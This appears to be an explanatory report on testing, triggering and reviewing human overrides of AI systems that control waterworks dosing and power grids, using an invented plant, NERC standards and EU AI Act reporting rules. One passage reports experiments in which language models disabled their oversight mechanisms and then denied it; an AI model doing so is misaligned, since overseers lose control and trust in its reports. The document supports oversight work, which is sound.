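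GridOptions gives operators in power-grid control rooms a list of plans for relieving overloaded lines. It was introduced at the advice stage, so operators can override it by ignoring it. The useful test for a tool like this is whether operators can still relieve the line in time when the list is empty or every plan on it is bad. Public descriptions focus on the plans it offers, so a grid company considering a similar tool should ask for the results of that test or run it.

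### An acceptance record for the invented works

The utility can put the whole case on one page. In this invented example, a tracer test showed that the first tenth of the water leaves the tank after 48 minutes, which is longer than it would take in many real tanks. The engineers are applying to widen the AI's limits after six months in closed loop.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Dosing AI, version 3.2 |
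| Requested control | Doses from 1.3 to 1.8 mg/L, changing by at most 0.1 mg/L in ten minutes |
| Time available | 43 minutes: 48 for the water to leave, less 5 before the alarm |
| Time required | 19 minutes in the slowest drill; doubled, 38. **Pass** |
| Simulator drills | 59, no failures: 13 on ordinary days, 24 at night, 12 in storm water, 10 with a second fault; all five crews took part |
| Failure rate supported | At most 5% for this mix of faults, but only 26% for drills with a second fault |
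| Live takeovers | 26 in six months, no failures |
| Stop tests on the plant | Both buttons, a cut wire, a frozen model, a lost network and a restarted server; the dose returned to 1.5 mg/L each time, and the AI stayed out until the supervisor used the key. **Pass** |
| Fallback tests | Fixed dose for 72 hours; pump on its hand switch for a full shift. **Pass** |
| Shadow mode | Three months; four out-of-range doses, all traced to a fouled analyser |
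| Advice stage | Crews rejected 57 of 60 planted bad doses. **Pass** |
| Known gaps | No operation in winter water; too few drills with a second fault |
| Dissent | One night operator finds the alarm hard to hear from the filter hall; second sounder to be fitted before approval takes effect |
| Decision | Accepted with an operator on site; not accepted for storm water or unattended running |
| Signatures | Process engineer, a shift operator who took part in the drills, and an engineer from another works with no role in the project |
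| Expires | After 12 months, or on any change to the model, analysers, tank or night staffing |

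## Testing the override while the system is in service

The acceptance record for the invented waterworks expires after 12 months because it describes the plant on the day of the tests, and much of what it covers can change afterwards without anyone noticing. For example, a stop button that has lost its connection looks the same as a working one, whereas a broken chlorine pump raises an alarm within minutes.

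### How a working stop fails later

A software update can disable a stop even if the button itself is unchanged. For example, new firmware on the dosing controller might reset the stored fallback dose from 1.5 mg/L to a factory value of zero. The water stays safe while the AI sets the dose, but chlorine dosing stops when someone presses the button. Network changes can also disable a stop. If a contractor gives the vendor's maintenance tool a second route to the chlorine pump, commands can bypass the selector that the button controls.

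If 15% of operators leave each year, nearly half of those who took part in the acceptance drills will be gone after four years. Those who remain may not have worked out a dose by hand since the drills. The fixed fallback dose can also become too low if the river water gradually uses up more chlorine.

Equipment can lose its hand controls too. A new motorised valve may have no handwheel, and a contractor refurbishing the dosing room may remove the pump's hand switch because nobody has used it for years. Each decision looks sensible by itself, and the utility may not notice their combined effect until somebody tries to run the works by hand.

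### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The attackers also wiped workstations and ruined communication devices in the substations, which hindered attempts to restore power from the control rooms. But the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and E&E News reported that crews drove out, found the open breakers and restored power by hand within six hours.

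Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, attribute the quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. The companies went without their automation for almost a year. Without hand-operated breakers, engineers would have improvised a way to restore power sooner than that, but crews would probably have needed much longer than six hours.

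This is a single case, and there was no similar company without manual controls to compare it with. It also involved regional networks. Marty Edwards, then head of the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for staff who cover one small region than for a company spread across several states.

Lee and Conway say the Ukrainian operators knew what to do when equipment failed, but had no way to detect or prevent an outsider's takeover of the controls. E-ISAC and SANS therefore recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and separate the control system from connected networks. A utility that uses an AI likewise has to practise taking control away from the AI, as well as running the plant afterwards.

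Some security specialists dislike the emphasis on manual operation. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a network security company, called it "a step backward" if it comes at the expense of cyberdefence, and argued for better patches and secure code. This is a reasonable objection to spending a security budget on old switches, but it applies less to AI, because even a perfectly secure model can set a bad chemical dose.

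### What the proof-test formula gives

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults in a safety function that people rarely use. Engineers have a simple formula for how much it helps. If faults that disable the stop arise at a constant rate, and each test finds and leads to the repair of every fault, then:

average chance that a hidden fault disables the stop ≈ fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2

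The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the rate is 2 in a million per hour, yearly testing (every 8,760 hours) gives 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.9%. Monthly testing (every 730 hours) gives about 0.07%.

The rate has to cover every part of the override, from the button to the equipment that acts on the water. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calculates it separately for the sensor, the logic and the final element, such as a valve, and adds the results. At the hypothetical waterworks, the sum would include the button and its wiring, the dosing controller and the chlorine pump.

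HSE limits the formula to small probabilities and to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as staff test them. If operators suspend the AI four times a year, the stop is outside those limits. Each of those suspensions also tests the stop, but any fault it reveals is found when someone needs the stop to work.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test "partial" if it detects only some failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a class of faults that no proof test reveals, so they appear only when the plant needs the function. The zero fallback dose would be such a fault if staff tested only the button.

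Suppose a monthly button check finds faults that make up 80% of the rate, and only a full transfer to the fallback finds the rest. The two groups need separate calculations, which are then added together:

| Testing at the invented works | Average chance that a hidden fault disables the stop |
|---|---|
| Full transfer every year, no button checks | 0.88% |
| Button check every month, no full transfer for ten years | 1.81% |
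| Button check every month, full transfer every year | 0.23% |
| Button check every month, full transfer every three months | 0.10% |

A single thorough test each year is therefore better than 12 superficial ones, and a combination is better still.

Testing can also cause faults. If a technician forgets to remove a test bypass after one test in 500, and nobody notices until the next test, the stop is out of action 0.2% of the time on average. That is nearly three times the 0.07% that the formula gives for monthly testing. More frequent tests would not reduce the 0.2%, because each test is another chance to leave the bypass in place. A second person should check that the stop is back in service.

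The formula's main limitation is that it leaves out human failure. The 59 clean drills before deployment supported a human failure rate of at most 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that either the equipment or the crew fails is about 5.8% with yearly equipment testing and 5.1% with monthly testing. A utility could therefore spend heavily on testing equipment and barely reduce the overall chance of failure. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a method that counts software and human failures as well as technical ones, but a utility still needs drills to find out how often its own crews fail.

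The formula also treats faults as random events spread evenly over time, but a faulty update disables the stop as soon as someone installs it. If that happens a week after the yearly test, the stop stays disabled for 51 weeks, so staff have to test after changes as well as on schedule.

### Four tests, from small to large

The programme below is for the invented works. It uses the acceptance record's figure of 43 minutes between the alarm and the first under-dosed water leaving the tank.

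| Test | Purpose | How often | What staff measure | Pass | Risk to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Check that the buttons and wiring still remove the AI's permission | Monthly | Seconds until the controller rejects a test command; whether the button stays latched | Rejection within 2 seconds; only the key restores permission | Almost none, as an operator sets the dose during the check |
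| Transfer to the fallback at low demand | Check that the plant runs safely after a stop | Every three months | Minutes until the dose settles; chlorine flow; residual on both analysers | Dose at 1.5 mg/L within 5 minutes; residual at the outlet never below 0.7 mg/L | Small, with an extra operator on site and a full reservoir |
| Unannounced fault on a simulator | Check that crews notice a fault and deal with it in time | Monthly for each of five crews | Minutes from the alarm until the water is safe; wrong diagnoses | 21 minutes or less, under half the time available | None, if someone else covers the control room |
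| Full shift without the AI | Check that staff can keep the works running | Twice a year for each crew, once at night | Residual; corrections by hand; postponed jobs | Residual within limits all shift; no safety task missed | Small to moderate; a supervisor can end the test |

Staff should do the tests in this order because a works should not attempt a live transfer if its button has failed. The utility should not rely on a stop it knows is broken, so if the stop fails any test, the AI should lose closed-loop control until someone has repaired the fault and repeated the test.

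The stop-signal check takes little effort, so the technician can vary it from month to month. One month the technician presses the control-room button, the next month the button at the dosing panel, and after that disconnects the wire or freezes the AI's signal. The check must include actually trying to send a command after the stop, because a lamp marked "AI off" may light when the button is pressed even if commands still get through.

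A transfer at low demand is safer for customers but can miss a weak pump. At half the normal flow, the fixed dose requires 1.35 kilograms of chlorine an hour. At full flow in a storm, the fallback dose of 2.0 mg/L requires 3.6 kilograms an hour. A worn pump that can deliver only 3 kilograms an hour would therefore pass every night-time test but deliver too little chlorine in the storm. At least once a year, staff should run the pump at its highest setting, perhaps into a measuring vessel instead of the water main.

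For the simulator test, a relief operator can arrive unannounced and send the person on duty to the simulator, where a fault appears without warning. If five crews each do this monthly, they complete 60 drills a year. If all 60 succeed, the utility has renewed its evidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, at least for the mix of faults it used.

A full-shift test reveals problems that a short test cannot. An operator can adjust the dose by hand for half an hour while ignoring everything else, but over eight hours someone also has to clean filters, take deliveries and hand over to the next crew. Staff should hide the AI's recommendations during the test, because operators may otherwise copy them. The AI can keep running in shadow mode so engineers can compare its doses with the crew's afterwards.

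A grid company can run the same four tests on an AI that dispatches generators, with a conventional dispatch program as the fallback. It should make the first live transfer on a night with plenty of reserve capacity, then repeat it during a morning rise in demand once the crews are confident.

### Is a live test worth the risk?

A test is complete only under real conditions, according to *Politiques de Tests Partiels & Systèmes de Sécurité* (2010), a French paper on partial testing, but such a test could often create more danger than it prevents. The figures for the invented works show that this concern is serious.

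Suppose each live transfer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disturbing the treatment, and the plant needs the stop once, at a random moment in ten years. With button checks alone, the chance that a hidden fault disables the stop is 1.81%. A yearly transfer reduces this to 0.23%, but the ten transfers carry a 1% chance of causing at least one disturbance. A transfer every three months reduces the chance of a disabled stop by only another 0.13 percentage points and raises the chance of a disturbance to about 4%.

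Whether the tests are worthwhile therefore depends on how bad each outcome would be. If the chlorine failed for five minutes during a night-time transfer at half flow, 75 cubic metres of undosed water would enter the tank. An extra operator would be beside the hand switch, and the full reservoir could supply the town for 12 hours at that demand. If the stop failed during a real fault at normal flow, 300 cubic metres of badly dosed water would enter the tank for every ten minutes that a lone operator spent looking for another way to correct the dose. At the waterworks, even quarterly transfers seem justified, particularly as they give crews practice in different seasons.

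The case for live testing is much weaker for an AI that switches power lines, because a failed test could black out a district, the harm that the stop should prevent. Engineers can instead test the stop in parts. The North American rules allow something similar for blackstart units, which are generators that can start without power from the grid. The test should show that the unit can energise a bus, the conductor that connects equipment at a substation. If the test can't include this, the tester must confirm the capability another way, such as by checking that the relay that closes the breaker receives power. While each breaker is out of service for maintenance, engineers could test the AI's stop by checking that the breaker's controller rejects the AI's commands. They could use a simulator to test the rest.

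A utility can also collect evidence from interruptions that would happen anyway. Installing a new model version usually interrupts the AI's control for a while, so staff can time the transfer to the fallback and check that the fallback works, at little extra risk. They should record the same information during real suspensions.

### What grid operators already test

Power companies in North America have long had to practise for the loss of a control centre. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2) requires a backup that does not depend on the main centre. The operator's plan must specify who decides to switch and allow no more than two hours to bring the backup fully into use.

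Operators must test the plan every year. They measure the time from a simulated loss of the main centre until the backup is fully working, then run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. On the scale of violations, a test shorter than half an hour is as serious as no test at all, and failing to measure the transition time is only one step less serious. This is a good template for an AI override because it tests how quickly control transfers, whether the fallback can keep running and whether it is independent. A utility would have to replace the two-hour limit with its own deadline.

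Two other NERC standards cover recovery from a blackout. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* requires operators of blackstart units to test them at least every three years and record how long each took to start. Grid operators must verify their restoration plans at least every five years and train control-room staff every year. Field staff with unusual tasks in the plan need only two hours of training every two years. *System Restoration Coordination* requires regional coordinators to hold two drills, exercises or simulations a year and to invite each grid operator in the plan at least once every two years. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, lists all three standards as approved.

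These rules have not always led companies to practise the hardest case. In a joint study with NERC, FERC (2017) asked eight utilities whether they could restore the grid after a blackout without their SCADA control systems. All eight said they could, with more time and more people, but most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises. The eight were volunteers whom the study team chose partly for their competence, so other utilities may have been less prepared.

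The study shows how much unnoticed work a control system does. Without the system, field staff would read voltages at substations and report them by phone or radio, while control room staff marked the state of each line with coloured pins on a paper diagram. Some utilities had found it hard to keep call-out lists up to date with holidays and absences. Many substations had a bed or two but lacked the food, water or toilets that staff would need for a long stay.

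The few utilities that had rehearsed operating without SCADA saw a need for refresher training for people doing unfamiliar jobs and security escorts for crews at remote sites. They also improved their meter-reading forms after filling them in during exercises. A waterworks would probably find similar gaps the first time it ran a full shift without its AI.

### What water utilities practise

The water sector has a voluntary equivalent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scheduled a two-hour national drill for 8 July 2026 in which drinking-water and wastewater utilities would keep working without telecommunications or the internet. Participants could either practise manual operation at their own plant or join a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response. A preparatory session in June covered ways to test the change from automatic to manual operation.

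The drill was about lost connections rather than a faulty AI, but the two overlap. WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre, says in *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill* (2026) that utilities would look for processes that depend on communications. A works whose dosing AI runs on a vendor's server would identify the AI as one of those processes. The drill would be less useful for an AI installed on site, because it would keep running.

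A two-hour drill on a weekday afternoon tests the override under easy conditions. A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who may suspend the AI or where the key is, but it can't reveal a seized valve. For a small utility that has never practised, a tabletop exercise is a sensible start, provided that a test at the plant follows.

### No published override tests of a utility's AI

No regulator or utility appears to have published the results of an override test on an AI that controls part of an energy or water service, though utilities may well carry out such tests privately. NERC's standard does not require operators to publish test results even for conventional control centres, although they must keep dated test records as evidence of compliance. Mushkani proposes periodic drills for AI in city infrastructure, but the proposal's numerical results come only from simulations.

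This leaves a utility with no outside figures for comparison. If its crews take 19 minutes to restore safe water, it cannot tell whether that is quick or slow for a plant of its kind. Regulators also can't see which designs cause trouble in practice. Companies may reasonably fear that publishing a failed test would alarm customers or help attackers. FERC's 2017 study suggests a way to address both concerns, because the team reported its findings without attributing them to particular utilities. A water regulator could collect override times and causes of failure on the same terms.

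### How tests mislead

If operators know when a test will start, someone will be waiting at the panel. In the under-dosing fault described earlier, such a test would cover only the last seven of the 25 minutes, because nobody would have to notice or diagnose the fault. Staff may also charge batteries or free a stiff valve the day before, removing faults that the test could have found.

Unannounced tests on a live plant carry their own risks. One person who is not taking part should know about the test and be able to end it, and everyone should know an agreed phrase that means a problem is real. For most faults, an unannounced test on the simulator gives much the same information with less risk.

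Managers may also choose the best crew for the test, especially if an inspector is watching. Even if they rotate a yearly test fairly among five crews, each crew is tested only once every five years. It is better to draw crews at random and keep a record for each operator, so that it is clear who has missed every drill through leave or illness.

Another common shortcut is to test the override button without checking how the plant responds. A technician may press the button, see the lamp light and sign the form while the stored fallback chlorine dose is still zero. Measuring chlorine in the water after the plant switches to the fallback dose would reveal the fault. The measurement should come from an analyser that the AI does not use.

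Rules can also encourage shortcuts. A NERC standard requires companies to test their cyber incident response plans at least every 15 months, but a paper drill is enough, according to a presentation by Texas RE, the regional body for the Texas grid. A company could meet the requirement for years without disconnecting anything. Paper drills are useful for testing decisions and contact lists, so a rule for AI overrides could accept them in addition to physical tests.

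An override can also pass every test while its performance declines. If the dose takes 2, 3, 4 and then 5 minutes to settle in successive transfers, the works has passed all four tests but will probably fail the next one. Engineers should plot the settling times and investigate any upward trend while the stop still works.

### Retesting after changes

FERC and NERC reviewed nine US utilities' recovery plans and recommended that companies verify and test changes to a restoration plan (FERC, 2016). They also called for clearer rules on which changes to the grid should trigger an update. Utilities that use AI need similar rules, because project managers may otherwise dismiss each change as too small to matter.

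| Change at the invented works | Retest before the AI regains closed-loop control |
|---|---|
| New model version or controller firmware | Stop signal, transfer to the fallback and one simulator drill per crew |
| New network connection or remote-access tool | Stop signal, with an attempt to send a dose by every route |
| New analyser, pump or valve | Transfer to the fallback, then operation by hand |
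| New water source or altered tank | New calculation of the fallback dose and the time available, then a transfer and simulator drills |
| New operator | Simulator drills and a supervised shift without the AI before working alone |

NERC's deadlines vary with the type of change. A control-centre operator has 60 days to update its backup plan after any change to it. A grid operator must submit a revised restoration plan before a planned permanent change that would affect its ability to carry out the plan, and within 90 days of identifying an unplanned one. The operator of a blackstart unit has 24 hours to report a known change that affects the unit's role in the plan.

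Sixty days would be too long for an AI, because a vendor that releases a new version every two weeks could install four before the utility had updated its documents. The dosing controller can enforce a stricter rule by accepting commands only from a version that has passed its tests. If the vendor installs another version overnight, the controller rejects its commands and the works runs on the fallback until staff have tested the new version.

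Frequent retesting costs money, and a utility might put off useful updates to avoid it. Grouping routine updates into one release every three months would let the works test them during the transfer it already plans. An urgent security patch should not wait that long. Staff can install it straight away and leave the AI in shadow mode until the stop has passed its test.

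## Suspending the AI, reviewing it and returning it to service

A drill ends once the crew has made the water safe, but after a real suspension someone still has to find out what went wrong and decide whether the AI may control the plant again, which can take weeks. Staff will manage this better if the utility has written down most of the procedure in advance, starting with the signs that they should suspend the AI.

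### Triggers to write down in advance

These are possible triggers for the invented works. The independent analyser is the one that neither the AI nor the dosing controller uses.

| Trigger | Value at the works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breached limit | Independent analyser reads below 0.5 mg/L | Operator presses the stop button, then looks for the cause |
| Disagreement between sensors | The AI's analyser and the independent one differ by more than 0.3 mg/L in two successive ten-minute comparisons | Controller switches to the fixed dose |
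| Loss of data | Three missed values | Controller switches to the fixed dose |
| Repeated overrides | Three in the same direction within a week | Supervisor suspends the AI the same day |
| Unexplained doubt | None | Anyone on shift may stop the AI and explain later |

Repeated overrides matter because a fault can build up through steps that each look minor. Perez describes such drift in software agents and cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. When operators keep raising the dose an AI sets, the AI may have a similar problem, but nobody will see it if each shift records only its own correction.

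Doubt should be a listed reason for suspending the AI because experienced operators often notice something wrong before they can explain it. The form they fill in afterwards should accept "not sure" as a reason.

Numerical triggers need checking against ordinary experience. Mushkani suggests, as an illustrative default, an override when the predicted hazard rate reaches 1 in 10,000 per hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a system could stay just below that threshold and still cause almost one hazardous event a year, far too many for a waterworks. After an override is triggered, Mushkani's procedure logs the evidence, notifies people, applies the fallback, starts a timer and opens a review, in that order. Software can do all this almost at once, but a lone operator should apply the fallback first.

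### False stops and missed ones

A more sensitive trigger stops a faulty AI sooner but also stops a healthy one more often. If F is the harm from a false stop and M the harm from a missed fault, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a missed fault at the waterworks does 100 times as much harm as a needless switch to the fixed dose, the threshold is about 1%, so operators should stop the AI even on a vague doubt. For an AI that dispatches generators during the morning rise in demand, a missed fault might do only four times as much harm as a false stop. The threshold would then be 20%, and it makes more sense for operators to do a quick check first.

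The same trade-off applies to the setting for sensor disagreement. Suppose the difference between two healthy analysers varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 mg/L, and the controller compares them every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. The table shows how often each setting would stop a healthy AI, and how long it would take on average to detect an analyser that suddenly starts reading 0.4 mg/L too high.

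| Stop when the difference exceeds | False stops a year | Average time to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mg/L once | 142 | 12 minutes |
| 0.3 mg/L twice running | 0.4 | 26 minutes |
| 0.4 mg/L once | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 0.5 mg/L once | 0.03 | 63 minutes |

With 142 false stops a year, staff would soon stop taking them seriously. The 0.5 mg/L setting almost never gives a false stop, but it is too slow, because the first affected water can leave the tank after 48 minutes. Requiring two readings in a row works well here, although the advantage would be smaller in practice because readings taken ten minutes apart tend to be similar. The 26-minute delay is acceptable because an error of this size would normally leave a true residual of about 0.6 mg/L. If the residual falls below 0.5 mg/L, the independent analyser raises its own alarm within minutes.

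Reminders might make people less reluctant to use the stop, which settings cannot do. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, according to Perez. Publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign, but a utility can easily give its staff similar reminders.

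### The first hour

The operator should first move the plant to its fallback, then confirm with an independent measurement that the plant is safe. Next, the operator should deal with any harm already in the system, such as under-dosed water in a tank or switching commands that a substation has not yet carried out. Saving records and informing people come after that, unless someone else is free to start on them sooner.

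On the night in this example, a storm muddies the river. The water uses up 1.1 mg/L of chlorine instead of 0.5, and mud on the AI's analyser makes it read 0.6 mg/L too high. The two changes cancel out, so the measured residual stays at 1.0 mg/L and the AI leaves the dose at 1.5 mg/L.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Storm water reaches the works; the true residual falls to 0.4 mg/L |
| 02:05 | The independent analyser raises an alarm, while the AI's screen still shows 1.0 |
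| 02:07 | The operator presses the stop button, and the controller sets the fixed dose of 1.5 |
| 02:08 | The lamp confirms the chlorine flow, but the independent reading stays at 0.4 |
| 02:12 | A hand test also gives 0.4 |
| 02:13 | The operator selects the storm setting, which raises the dose to 2.0 |
| 02:18 | The independent analyser reads 0.9; the tank has taken in 540 cubic metres of under-dosed water |
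| 02:28 | A standby pump starts adding chlorine at the tank outlet |
| 02:35 | The operator copies the AI's records and blocks the vendor's remote access |
| 02:40 | The operator calls the supervisor, who informs the vendor and the health authority |
| 02:48 | The first under-dosed water can now reach the outlet; samples taken after the standby pump read about 1.0 |
| 03:00 | The supervisor arrives and takes over the calls and records |

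The stop worked, but the dose did not change because the fixed dose was the one the AI was already using. An operator who trusted the lamp would have looked for the cause while under-dosed water kept entering the tank. The 540 cubic metres also needed treatment after the dose had recovered. The extra chlorine at the outlet has time to work because the water then passes through the downstream reservoir.

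On a power network, the operator would check which breakers are really open, cancel the AI's remaining schedule and warn neighbouring control rooms before they react to the change.

### Preserving the evidence

Switching off the AI's server may seem the safest response, but Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs. It is better to block the AI's commands and leave the computer running. Staff should then save:

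- the model version, its settings and its limits
- the data the AI received and every command it sent
- the commands the controller accepted or rejected
- alarms, screen displays and operators' actions
- readings from independent instruments, and water samples

The copy should be stored where neither the AI nor the vendor can change it. It should be made quickly, because many systems replace detailed data with averages after a few days.

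Repairs can destroy evidence too. In the EU, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, replaced hardware, changed settings, disabled monitoring tools and modified logs or sensor data among the changes to consider. At the works, a technician who wiped the mud off the analyser could remove the best evidence of what happened. The technician should first test the analyser against a sample of known strength and photograph it, then store it uncleaned and fit a spare.

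These provisions bind the provider, so a utility should set a similar rule for its own staff and write one into the vendor's contract. The rule must not delay anything needed to keep people safe. Laws on stopping AI add little on what to preserve during a stop. Perez found only one partial rule, in China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services, which require providers to store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. Korea's five-year retention period for high-impact AI would also be a reasonable minimum for incident records.

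### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the AI caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It also sets final deadlines for reporting, which run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
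| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A utility that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it waits three days to inform the provider, the two-day limit may already have passed. Perez would have utilities report to the authority and the provider at the same time. Utilities can come close to that now by notifying the authority a minute after the provider.

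The term "irreversible" is difficult to apply. Under the Commission's draft, a disruption is serious if, for example, it may cause an imminent threat to life by harming basic supplies. Signs that it is irreversible include the destruction of specialised equipment that is hard to replace, and the contamination of water, soil or air. A six-hour blackout might be serious but reversible, unless it destroyed a major transformer. If the 540 cubic metres of under-dosed water had reached the town and carried pathogens, the two-day limit would probably apply, even though staff could flush the pipes. If it is still unclear after two days whether the limit applies, the draft calls for an initial report. In the example, no under-dosed water reached customers untreated, so there was probably no serious incident, though the utility's separate duty to warn of a risk could still apply.

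Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive as an example. This exemption could cover a utility that builds its own AI, but a software vendor may have no equivalent duties and would then have to report in full. The contract with the vendor should state who reports what.

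The European Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. Like the authorities' powers over high-risk systems, the article will probably have little effect on utilities before December 2027. The guidance still appears to be a draft, although the Act required it by August 2025.

Korea's closest equivalent is in a draft notice on AI safety, which Baker Botts says would require a report within seven days of a serious incident. The notice applies to very large models, so it would not cover an ordinary dosing AI. Article 34 sets no reporting deadline for high-impact AI, but a utility still has to check its obligations under water, energy and cybersecurity law. After a grave accident, the utility also cannot rely on Korea's grace period for investigations and fines, because the US International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of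 life.

### Finding the cause

The review starts with a single timeline of what the plant did, what the AI received and sent, and what people saw and did. Before combining the logs, reviewers have to correct for clock errors. If the AI's server runs three minutes fast, a command sent two minutes before the 02:05 alarm will appear to have come after it. Reviewers should also interview the operator within a day, before the operator sees the logs, because people easily adjust their memories to fit a record. Mushkani recommends "blameless" reviews that connect each root cause to a corrective action. An operator who expects punishment has a reason to leave out the five minutes spent on a hand test.

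Reviewers can then replay the night. They feed the saved data to the same model version and check that it produces the same commands. If it does not, the saved record is incomplete or the model behaves partly at random, and they need to know which. Next they change one thing at a time. At the works, the replay and the interviews point to four causes:

- **Sensor:** The muddy analyser hid the fall in chlorine. With the true reading of 0.4 mg/L, the AI would have started to raise the dose.
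- **Model:** The AI also received data showing that the river had turned muddy, but it gave them too little weight to question a normal chlorine reading.
- **Integration:** The acceptance record excluded storm water, but nothing in the controls enforced this. Even with a clean analyser, the AI would have needed at least 20 minutes to reach its upper limit of 1.8 mg/L, which would have left a residual of only 0.7.
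- **Staffing:** The day shift had seen a storm warning and did not pass it on. The night operator then waited for a hand test before selecting the storm setting, and took 23 minutes from the alarm to make the water safe, two more than the drills allow.

If the reviewers had blamed only the muddy analyser, the works would have bought a better sensor and left the AI in control during the next storm. The replay also helps determine whether the AI legally counts as a cause of the harm, because the Commission's draft treats it as one if the harm would not have occurred without the AI's incident or malfunction.

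Reviewers should also not rely on a language-model agent's own account of what it did. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it afterwards.

### Who is independent enough to judge

The vendor, the project manager and the operator on duty should all give evidence after an incident, but none of them should decide what caused it. The vendor knows the model best but has a product to defend, the project manager may have promised savings, and the operator is a witness. Utilities usually cannot inspect the model they use, and AI has no counterpart to aviation's independent investigators, so Perez proposes giving utilities access to the provider's testing and validation documents. A utility can ask for this access in the contract, along with the means to replay a saved version of the model.

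A more independent review takes longer, so the reviewer's independence should increase with the harm. If an operator stops the AI because of a doubt and nothing was wrong, an engineer who did not work on the AI can check the records the same day. If unsafe water nearly left the works, as it did here, an engineer from another utility should lead the review. If people fell ill, the utility should not choose the reviewer.

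### Conditions for return

Before the AI returns to service, reviewers must either find the cause of the event or show that a repeat would do no harm. Suppose the AI once cut the dose by 0.2 mg/L and replays cannot reproduce the cut. With a lower limit of 1.4 mg/L on the dose, any repeat in normal water would still leave a residual of 0.9 mg/L, so the AI can return while reviewers keep looking for the cause. If they always had to find the cause first, one unexplained event could keep a useful system out of service indefinitely.

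Aviation regulators have used a similar approach. The US regulator grounded Boeing 787s after two battery incidents in January 2013. It let them fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method, before the accident investigation had finished. It grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and that aircraft needed new software and pilot training. The regulator lifted the order 20 months later, but each aircraft had to undergo specified corrections before it could fly again. Perez notes that neither order set a return date. A fixed date would have put pressure on engineers to finish whether or not the repair worked.

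The works follows the same principle, using the retests it already requires after a change.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A technician tests and stores the muddy analyser; the works runs without the AI, with an extra operator on each shift |
| 2–5 | An engineer from another works leads the replay and interviews |
| 8 | Engineers connect the river's turbidity monitor to the controller, so that muddy water removes the AI's permission; a new procedure tells operators to select the storm setting before doing a hand test |
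| 9–12 | The stop and the transfer to the fallback pass their tests; all five crews complete a storm drill within 18 minutes |
| 13–19 | The AI runs in shadow mode with no unexplained doses |
| 20 | The outside engineer confirms that the fixes address the findings; a named supervisor approves the restart and turns the key, limiting the AI to 1.4–1.6 mg/L |
| 50 | After 30 days without a new fault, the supervisor restores the old limits of 1.3–1.8 mg/L |

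The restart takes place on a weekday morning when the reservoir is full, because the first hours after it are the riskiest. An AI that switches power lines cannot be limited to a narrower dose range, so it could return to service by proposing each step for an operator to approve.

### Should the law decide who restarts the AI?

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let an official order a stop, sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Perez also wants the orders to state the conditions for restart and who may certify that the company has met them. A similar process took place informally in June 2026, when Anthropic trained a filter that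 blocked the weakness the US government had pointed to, the government validated the filter, and the company restored access to its models in stages.

There is a good case for letting the utility decide when to restart the AI. A utility knows its plant better than an AI regulator does, and most suspensions are minor. If every suspension meant waiting a month for official approval, operators would suspend the AI less often, and the rule would make the plant more dangerous. But the utility also saves money by restarting early, and the people who chose the AI may find it hard to accept that it should stay off.

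Who approves the restart should depend on what happened. If the suspension harmed nobody, the utility should decide, as long as it keeps a record that an inspector can check. If unsafe water has reached customers, or an authority ordered the stop, someone outside the utility should agree to the restart. In every case, the law could require the utility to establish the limits of the cause, test the fix and name the person who approves the restart, while leaving dose limits and test periods to the people who run the plant.

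### When the suspension lasts

Suspending the doser for 20 days uses only about 86 kilograms of extra chlorine, if the fixed dose is 0.1 mg/L higher than the AI's would have been, but the extra operator on each shift adds 480 hours of work. A utility that cut its night staff after installing the AI may have nobody to work those hours, and its remaining operators will be tired by the second week.

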